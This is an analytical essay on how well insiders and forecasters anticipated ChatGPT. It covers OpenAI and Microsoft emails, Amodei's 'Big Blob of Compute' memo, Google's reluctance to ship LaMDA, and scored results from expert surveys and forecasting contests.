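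### OpenAI's emails

In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that large computer clusters helped but mattered less than ideas. By 12 July 2017 he put much more weight on hardware, writing that OpenAI would "need to exponentially increase our hardware spend" each year and could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For the coming year, he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run.

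He argued that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what anyone can discover. Researchers had been unable to speed up one experiment by using many GPUs, but Facebook had just spread a single training run across 256 of them with almost no loss of efficiency.

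OpenAI published its chart of training compute ten months later, so its staff were less than a year ahead of the public on the growth of inputs. The same email was much less reliable on other subjects.

| Sutskever's prediction, July 2017 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly right, since Google's Meena came close to the human score for small talk |
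| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Wrong by the deadline |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Wrong by the deadline |
| No more adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Wrong |
| Deep learning hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2021 or 2022 | Far too high; computing speed per dollar rose about fourfold in five years |

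Quoting only Sutskever's predictions about spending and chatbots could make him look extraordinarily prescient. He was also asking a major donor for money, which is a reason to expect his predictions to be optimistic.

He was also wrong about the route. He expected researchers to find the missing algorithm by making simulated agents compete. In an update to Musk the month before, he had described work on the video game *Dota 2*, a robotic hand, and "self play as a key path to AGI". He didn't mention predicting text, unless it was among the "few more cool smaller projects" at the end. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that the *Dota* bot's sharp improvement was making people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

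On 17 December 2018, two months before GPT-2's launch, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and that he hoped it could produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year. The next lines of the email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are blacked out. GPT-2 was writing passable short stories by February 2019, but the dialogue bot took almost four years. Altman gave no probability, but no other published email from this period comes as close to describing ChatGPT. A forecaster who had read his email in February 2019 might well have expected ChatGPT about three years too early.

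Nine days later, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the company's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. He greatly overestimated how much money it needed for its next big advance, since the final training run for GPT-3 cost only about $5 million. Musk wasn't a neutral judge, because he had left the board that February after failing to get control of the company. However, his forecast assumed that resources wouldn't change dramatically, and he could say that they did, since Microsoft invested $1 billion seven months after he wrote.

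In March 2019, a month after GPT-2's launch, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, but it didn't yet have a product in mind. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI said it expected to raise "many billions of dollars" for computing and other costs, but that it could create the most value by developing technology and "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe AGI, though it was open to licensing in the meantime. Altman told Musk that the first investors understood they "should never expect a profit". By February 2021, according to GeekWire, Altman was telling Microsoft that he wanted to make it "a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

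### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" memo

Dario Amodei worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then co-founded a rival company, Anthropic, which he now runs. He is often said to have foreseen the gains from scaling, partly because of an internal memo titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He has described the memo in two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) and *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). In the 2023 interview he said he still hadn't published it.

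According to Amodei, the memo argued that clever new methods matter much less than people think and that only a few things matter a lot. He listed seven such things in 2026.

| Factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| Compute | How much raw computing power goes into training |
| Quantity of data | How much there is to learn from |
| Quality and breadth of data | Whether the data covers a wide range of the world |
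| Training time | How long the model trains |
| A scalable objective | A goal that bigger models can keep getting better at, such as predicting text |
| Normalization and conditioning (two factors) | Keeping the numbers stable so that a large model trains smoothly |

He illustrated the third factor with GPT-1, GPT-2's predecessor, which trained on fiction. Getting better at predicting fiction didn't help it much with other kinds of text. Broad abilities appeared only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from across the web.

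His 2023 list added the number of parameters and whether a network's design suits its data, left out training time, and ended with a factor he could not remember. The main idea was the same, but without the memo outsiders cannot tell how specific the original was. In 2026 he counted RLHF as an example of a scalable objective. If the original was that broad, almost any method that later worked would have fitted it, so it would have been a better guide to research than to what would exist by 2022.

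The memo's date is also uncertain. In 2026 Amodei said he had held the hypothesis since 2017 and that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. In 2023 he placed the memo around the time of the transformer paper, which came out in June 2017. He may have been thinking of early work on GPT-1 inside OpenAI or have misremembered by a year. The date matters because he also said that GPT-1 was what really convinced him about language. If he wrote the memo in mid-2018 rather than mid-2017, it was partly a reaction to GPT-1 and not purely a prediction.

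Amodei traced his view to his work on speech recognition at Baidu, where he started after 2012. He tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and performance kept improving in the same regular way. Baidu's researchers published their error curves in 2017, so others could have drawn some of the same conclusions.

He was not certain even in 2019. He told Patel that when he first saw "the scaling" that year, it was "a 50/50 thing", and that he thought it much more likely than other people did. They were discussing whether AI would become as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center", so he probably meant even odds on something well beyond ChatGPT. He was also recalling the number seven years later.

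Amodei's 2023 account of his mistakes is more useful, because a company head has less reason to make up mistakes than successes. When he first looked at GPT-3, he thought it had largely grasped the essence of language. He expected more scaling to work but wondered whether it would be better to add as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. Scaling then kept improving models more than he had expected. The reinforcement learning that helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

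Amodei told Patel that he could predict average loss very well, but not when models would learn arithmetic or programming. He called his record "terrible" at predicting when a commercial explosion would come and what form it would take, and said he didn't know of anyone with a great one. He had inside knowledge of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so if he couldn't predict the public's response, better technical information probably wouldn't have helped an outsider much.

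### Microsoft's doubts

In 2016 Microsoft agreed to give OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million. In August 2017 Altman asked for about $300 million worth, at list prices, to train a team of bots to play *Dota 2*. Microsoft's cloud executives decided it would cost too much, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, though he did see that OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. By January 2018, the executive responsible for the relationship couldn't find anyone at Microsoft willing to sponsor a bigger deal. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, said he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and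 had seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

Altman also offered to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, and work with it in return for more support. Windows Central reports that Xbox was open to working together but struggled to justify the research cost, and that Scott wasn't sure what Microsoft would gain. The executives' strongest reason for continuing was fear of losing OpenAI to a competitor. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, said his worst case was OpenAI leaving for Amazon, criticizing Microsoft and then producing "some big new innovation" with a competitor.

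These doubts were reasonable in January 2018, when even GPT-1 hadn't come out and the project on offer was a video game. They are weak evidence of how Microsoft would have judged a language model.

### What alarmed Kevin Scott

On 12 June 2019, Scott sent a very different assessment to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. In his exchange with Nadella, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott admitted that he had been highly dismissive of AI laboratories when they were competing at games, which "was a mistake". He started to take them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

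His example was BERT-large, a language model Google published in October 2018. It had 340 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2, and was better suited to analyzing text than to writing it. Although Microsoft could follow Google's design, it took about six months to train its own copy because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so by Scott's reckoning it had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones.

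Microsoft could already see the results in Google's products. On one of Microsoft's measures of how well search engines answered questions, Google's score had just jumped by ten percentage points because of models like BERT. Scott also thought that Gmail's sentence autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft had very smart researchers, but that its deep learning teams were small and the company was "multiple years behind" on scale. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this".

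An outsider could have read the BERT paper but wouldn't have known how badly Microsoft was struggling to reproduce it. Scott's email is therefore good evidence that by mid-2019 a well-informed executive thought bigger language models were already worth a lot of money. He was worried about search and email, though, so his message isn't a forecast of ChatGPT.

Much of Scott's reasoning is missing because the last two of the email's four pages are completely blacked out. The email came out through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Confino's *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). Despite the subject line, the readable parts are mostly about Google and barely mention OpenAI. Whatever Scott wrote about OpenAI's own prospects was probably redacted.

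### What the billion dollars shows

Later that June, Scott and Hood formally asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. As GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial, Scott warned in their memo that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He said building a program without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. He also wanted a customer whose demands on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would be heavy enough to show the company what to build next.

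Gates disagreed, according to Nadella, who testified that Gates had wanted Microsoft "to just do our own" AI work. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Nadella recalled Gates saying, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars," though he introduced the quotation with "I think". Gates could still have expected language models to be valuable but not trusted a small nonprofit laboratory to develop them.

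Microsoft announced the investment on 22 July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling the results. It also described the stake as partly a way to promote Azure's AI services. Hood had told colleagues the week before that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from OpenAI's use of Azure. A large part of Microsoft's investment would therefore come back as payment for computing, and the deal kept OpenAI away from Amazon.

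So the investment was partly insurance against Google and Amazon, and it might have made sense even if language models had never done more than improve search. We also can't read a high probability of success from an investment with a large possible payoff. If a bet pays M times the stake when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the investor breaks even at this probability:

p = 1 / M

OpenAI's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so a 1% chance of earning the maximum would have been enough to break even on average. In January 2023, Microsoft projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its money, so it would have needed a 14% chance of that return. These calculations ignore the time value of money and the benefits to Azure, but they illustrate why someone could invest a billion dollars and still think they would probably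 lose it. Nadella testified in 2026 that the return could just as easily have been zero.

Nadella also testified that he and Scott had chosen OpenAI because they thought its work on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. That would have been an impressive judgment in 2019, but he was defending Microsoft in court, and the readable parts of Scott's email don't confirm it.

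The documents from just before ChatGPT are stronger evidence about business expectations. According to GeekWire, Nadella wrote in an April 2022 email, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, that he worried Microsoft would end up like IBM and OpenAI like Microsoft. IBM had used the young Microsoft's software in its personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. That October, Musk complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. So before ChatGPT came out, some investors already expected OpenAI to become a very big business.

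People at OpenAI seem to have expected a different kind of business from the one ChatGPT created. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, which Microsoft reportedly wanted to see before investing again. OpenAI responded by hiring salespeople and expanding its business with large companies.

Outsiders couldn't have used all of this evidence at the time. Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but kept that secret until January 2023. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have known only about the first $1 billion and might have thought Microsoft was still waiting to see the results of that investment.

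### Why Google did not release a chatbot first

Google was better placed than OpenAI in several ways. It had invented the transformer, and by January 2020 it had Meena, which it called the best chatbot in the world. Google trained Meena on 341 gigabytes of text, 8.5 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-2, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

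At least some people at Google understood what language models might become. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, told Patel in 2025 that predicting the next word had struck him early on as "the best problem in the world", because a system that did it very well could do pretty much anything. He was speaking in hindsight, but his career choices support the claim. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 report that relies heavily on current and former employees, describes how Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena, spent years trying to get it released. They told colleagues that such chatbots would revolutionize how people search the internet. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they gave up senior jobs at Google to found a chatbot company, Character Technologies.

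Google's executives had seen the technology too. The team gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai showed recordings of it answering questions as Pluto and as a paper airplane. When Shazeer and De Freitas prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay, but wouldn't promise to release the chatbot. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, the company decided against it after he caused a controversy by concluding that LaMDA was sentient.

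So Google held back for reasons other than a failure to foresee that a program could hold a good conversation. Its leaders rejected an early release of Meena, saying it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. They also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion revenue in 2022. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, gives a similar explanation in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, citing fears of bad publicity and the memory of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly goaded into praising Hitler.

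Google did use language models, as Scott had noticed in 2019. It put them into search and Gmail, where users could easily ignore a bad suggestion, but held back its chatbot, where mistakes would be obvious and a good answer might replace a page of advertisements. OpenAI had no search business to lose, and it had a revenue target of $100 million.

Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted the chatbot released, and no internal Google emails comparable to Microsoft's have become public. Google's own explanation was that a research prototype is far from a product that people can safely use every day. This was partly a judgment about what the technology could do, and it had some basis, since tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

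ChatGPT also made things up, but people used it anyway. If Google's executives misjudged something, it was probably how many mistakes the public would tolerate. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the same technology, and said that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect.

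## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments are a better guide to what informed people in general expected than the emails from the Musk lawsuit, because the organizers ask everyone the same question and keep the wrong answers as well as the right ones. The emails record what a few unusual people expected, and lawyers chose which emails to publish.

In 2016, machine learning researchers predicted the overall pace of AI progress about right, but AI improved faster at language and coding than they expected. In 2021 and 2022, researchers and professional forecasters knew far more about language models but still underestimated how much the models would improve.

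### The 2016 survey of researchers

For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, about one in five. Each respondent estimated when each of four tasks, picked at random from a list of 32, would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if a top laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would make that decision, so they were not estimating when a product would come out.

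Half of the 352 respondents gave the number of years until the chance that a task would be feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person was asked about four tasks, so a typical task got at most about 44 answers, or 22 in each format.

The table gives the median answers for seven language and coding tasks, along with the medians from 2022, when AI Impacts repeated the survey. The last column gives the year AI first managed each task, as judged in Alexander's 2023 review of AI forecasts, *Through a Glass Darkly*.

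| Task | 2016 survey: even chance by | 2016 survey: chance by 2026 | 2022 survey: even chance by | First done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 50% | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert who can search the web | 2021 | 50% | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
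| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | 2032 | 2022 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2023 | 50% | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a human operator | 2022 | 40% | 2027 | not by 2023 |

The essay forecast looks exactly right in only one of the two question formats. Researchers who gave a year expected an even chance of AI managing the task by 2023, while those who gave probabilities expected it by 2036. AI had managed five tasks by 2023, all at least four years earlier than the group giving probabilities had expected.

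Nobody knows which question format is more accurate. People usually give later dates when asked for probabilities, but Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's predictions, found later dates for only five of the ten tasks checked. The dates were the same for three tasks and earlier for two.

### Scoring the 2016 answers

Alexander used the first format and found the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2022, but it still hadn't.

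Levermore used the same format but a formal measure, the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and the researchers had expected about nine. Moving all their dates 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer would have made the score worse.

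The researchers were good at predicting how many milestones AI would reach, but less good at predicting which ones. A forecaster who expected nine successes and gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. That comparison is a little harsh on the researchers, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. For example, their answers imply a chance of nearly 40% for the essay by his cutoff, but he entered it as 10%.

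He also ruled that AI had not yet accomplished the essay task. This surprised a reader of the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, because essays seemed to be a central use of ChatGPT. Reversing this one ruling would worsen the researchers' Brier score to 0.24, hardly better than always saying 50%.

The definition of "feasible" makes the essay task even harder to judge. If ChatGPT's essays were good enough in December 2022, a top laboratory that set out to produce them in late 2021 could presumably have done so within a year, so the task was already feasible in late 2021. The median answer of 2023 was slightly late, exactly right or too early, depending on the judge.

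### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again between 12 June and 3 August 2022, mostly with the same questions. By then, InstructGPT had been available for months, and Google had published PaLM's results. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 738 replies from about 4,271 people contacted, a 17% response rate.

The answers were much worse. Alexander, writing in 2023, counted nine milestones that AI had already reached. The respondents' median date was too late for all nine, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. AI had already done some of the tasks when they answered. The median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019.

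Questions about tasks already achieved might have confused respondents, who may have assumed they were misreading the questions. But Alexander also looked at five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about four months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. By the survey's definition, the right answer was zero years, because OpenAI built such a system within a year.

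Alexander suggests that people answer such questions by judging how hard a task sounds, and that they give the same number of years for the same difficulty whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later, half the six-year shift that would fit his explanation exactly. Giving good answers to questions with no definite answer was ten years away in both surveys. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. Seven years for an essay was a good guess in 2016, but by 2022 even three years was too long.

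Many respondents also had no special knowledge of language models. A researcher who works on robot arms can publish at the same conferences and may never have tried GPT-3.

ChatGPT had surprisingly little effect on when researchers expected AI to be able to do particular tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The expected dates for the same 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, though the dates for 11 of them moved later.

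The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved more, from 2060 to 2047. But the wording of the question made a larger difference. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents asked when this milestone would arrive said in 17 years on average, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. That gap suggests few respondents had thought the question through.

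### Whether the experts were surprised

In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued that the progress of 2022 and 2023 was surprising. Alexander opened his review by saying that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked to. They differ mostly in which survey they emphasize, because Cotra and Piper also called the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, and Alexander called the 2022 answers exceptionally poor.

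The 2016 average also combines errors in opposite directions. Both Planned Obsolescence and Levermore found that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers had expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. In the average, milestones that came late, such as laundry folding and *Angry Birds*, offset ones that came early, such as writing working code. The average is a fair way to judge forecasts of AI as a whole, but a forecast of ChatGPT needed only the language predictions.

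How surprised people should have been depends on the question format and the judge. Measured against the dates that respondents gave directly, three of the five language tasks that AI had managed by 2023 came four or five years early, one came on time and one came a year late. Alexander graded translation and phone banking as overdue. A reader of the 2016 results could therefore have expected AI to write essays and answer factual questions by the early 2020s, with wide uncertainty. By mid-2022, the researchers no longer expected either that soon.

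Cotra and Piper also relied on what experts said afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. Such statements seem sincere, but they don't show what the speaker would have predicted, or how confidently.

### Language researchers and the scaling hypothesis

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey of people who work on language technology, a field known academically as natural language processing (NLP). The survey collected 480 responses in May and June 2022. One of its statements was a strong version of the scaling hypothesis: existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language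 technology.

Only 17% agreed or leaned towards agreeing. Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%.

Months before ChatGPT, researchers in the field thought belief in scaling was almost three times as common as it was. Believers in scaling ran the best-funded laboratories and produced the most talked-about results, which may have made them seem more numerous. An outsider who asked a researcher what the field believed would have heard a view much closer to OpenAI's than the one researchers held.

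The statement was also far stronger than what a researcher had to believe to predict ChatGPT. A researcher could reject it because of rare languages or medical translation and still expect a good English chatbot within the year. The 17% figure therefore means that few experts accepted the boldest claim about scale, and the other 83% may still have expected progress to continue.

### The Hypermind contest

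The clearest failure to foresee progress in language models was in a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Entries stayed open until the end of September, so the forecasts roughly reflect what skilled people expected at the end of 2021.

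Two benchmarks tested language models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, had been public for a year, and GPT-3 had scored 44%. MATH consists of problems from high-school math contests, and the best model got 6.9% of them right. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the results for the first deadline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
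|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90% range normally leaves a 5% chance on each side, so the forecasters as a group gave each of the two language results less than about a 5% chance. The MATH result was much further outside the forecast range. According to Cotra and Piper, the forecasters had thought even a score of 20% extremely unlikely.

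If the four questions had been independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have missed two or more of these ranges only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depended on progress in language models, so a single mistake about how fast those models would improve could explain both misses.

By the end of 2021, DeepMind had reported an MMLU score of 60% for Gopher, already above the forecasters' prediction for mid-2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla then set the record of 67.5% with no more training compute than Gopher, so even an exact forecast of compute would not have predicted that gain.

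"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", by contrast, had reported that scores on MATH rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better methods as well as scale. This seemed right for most of the contest. The best published score was still about 7% in the last week of June 2022, so the forecast of 12.7% looked too high.

Then Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, and it scored 50.3% when Google took the most common final answer from many attempts. Cotra and Piper date the paper to 29 June, the day before the deadline, while Steinhardt recalls it coming out on the day of the deadline.

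If Google had published its result a week later, the contest would have recorded an overestimate for 2022. But that would have been an accident of timing, since the forecasters expected only 21% by June 2023 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, three years after Google reached it.

Weak incentives may have contributed to the forecasting errors. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without the limit his range for MMLU might well have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, and he called his prediction "quite poor".

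Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The group used software without the limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Forecasters might have done better to look at past benchmarks than to rely on opinions about math. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Scores on new benchmarks start low partly because few people have tried them. When only a couple of models have been tested and both did badly, forecasters should allow for a large jump once a well-funded team takes an interest.

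### Steinhardt's own expectations

When the forecasts came in, Steinhardt thought they were too optimistic. He was particularly surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have included it. He believed he expected faster progress than most machine learning researchers did, and his students agreed. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

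Steinhardt concluded that the typical researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. That is plausible, but he had no recorded predictions from typical researchers, and he later doubted the comparison. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he said that his picture of expert opinion had come from informal hallway conversations. Experts did better when they wrote down probabilities and had a small reward for accuracy.

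Steinhardt's own record also improved. In July 2022 he published forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. For a time their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, though Steinhardt estimated that just combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%.

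People made these better forecasts after Minerva's results had shown how fast scores could rise, so the forecasts are evidence that people can learn from a surprise, but not that they could have predicted it.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions and earn points for accuracy. It combines users' predictions into one forecast, giving more weight to users who have done well before. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt in his comparison for 2023. Metaculus' question on MATH scores, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), opened on 4 July 2022, so its users had seen Minerva too.

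The site's best-known record for earlier years is a question about when a single AI system will pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. According to Alexander, the forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years and fell sharply around April 2022, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it.

Most commenters linked the drop in 2022 to PaLM. One wrote that its results, though predictable, "still remove uncertainty". That is reasonable, since someone only fairly confident in a trend should become more confident when it holds. But PaLM's average score was right on the trend from GPT-3, so forecasters who had trusted that trend in 2020 had little reason to change their dates by a decade or more. The rise between the two drops is harder to justify, because nothing comparable had happened to suggest that AI was slowing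 down.

These forecasters responded only weakly to ChatGPT, probably because they followed the research closely and already knew by November 2022 that models could answer questions and write essays. The product and the public's response were mostly what was new, and the question didn't cover either.

Metaculus also had questions about smaller, measurable outcomes. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 of them, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall the forecasts weren't biased in either direction, but users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

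This seems to contradict the idea that inputs are easier to forecast than abilities, partly because the computing questions were mostly about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that run scientific simulations. Some of the top machines had no GPUs. A forecaster could be too optimistic about TOP500 machines and still be right about the hardware that trains language models.

Prieto also found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, meaning a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. Top Metaculus users and AI safety experts had done much better, and shown no bias, on an earlier set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. The questions and forecasters differed between the two sets, so the decline doesn't prove that AI became harder to predict.

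### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest organized attempt to forecast AI before ChatGPT, ended one month before ChatGPT's launch. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or so. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations as well as accuracy.

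*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the forecasts as of 31 October 2022. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. On the same date, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for a somewhat easier version and 2040 for a somewhat harder one.

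Only about 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question, and only nine of those experts specialized in AI. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In a survey after the tournament, 26% of superforecasters gave at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

The benchmark forecasts are easier to score. Participants predicted MATH scores for 2024, and the superforecasters' 95th percentile was initially only 55%. They had apparently not noticed Minerva, which had just scored 50.3%. A model passed 55% by June 2023, a year early. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but Steinhardt still ranked them below the AI experts, whose median forecast had reached 80%. He based this ranking partly on newer Metaculus forecasts because the 2024 results weren't yet in.

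One participant recalled skipping the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did and while others in the tournament were still trying to estimate the answer.

The participants underestimated inputs as well. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4's run had cost about $40 million, and Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute in early 2025. Allowing for cheaper chips, that suggests Grok-3 cost nearly $400 million, five years before the date in the question. The experts started with higher estimates but lowered them after talking with the superforecasters. Growth in spending was one of the more predictable developments for anyone who had studied the trend, but many careful forecasters had not studied it.

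### Where the chatbot was missing

Few of the questions from before 2021 were about language models, and the 2016 survey took place before the transformer existed. Researchers in that survey made a separate prediction for each task, such as writing an essay or answering factual questions, so they never had to consider one program that could do all of the tasks passably.

Of the 32 tasks, phone banking was probably the closest to a usable assistant. The program had to help customers with unusual requests and annoy them no more than a human operator would, and no other task's definition included the user's patience. The researchers gave AI an even chance of meeting this standard by 2022.

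None of the questions in these surveys and contests covered how many people would use a chatbot. Prieto's set included economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but those depend on much more than one product. Someone may well have predicted a popular chatbot on a smaller forecasting question, but the well-known records don't show how likely informed people thought it was.

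### Forecasts after ChatGPT

The tendency to underestimate AI progress continued after ChatGPT made language models famous. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

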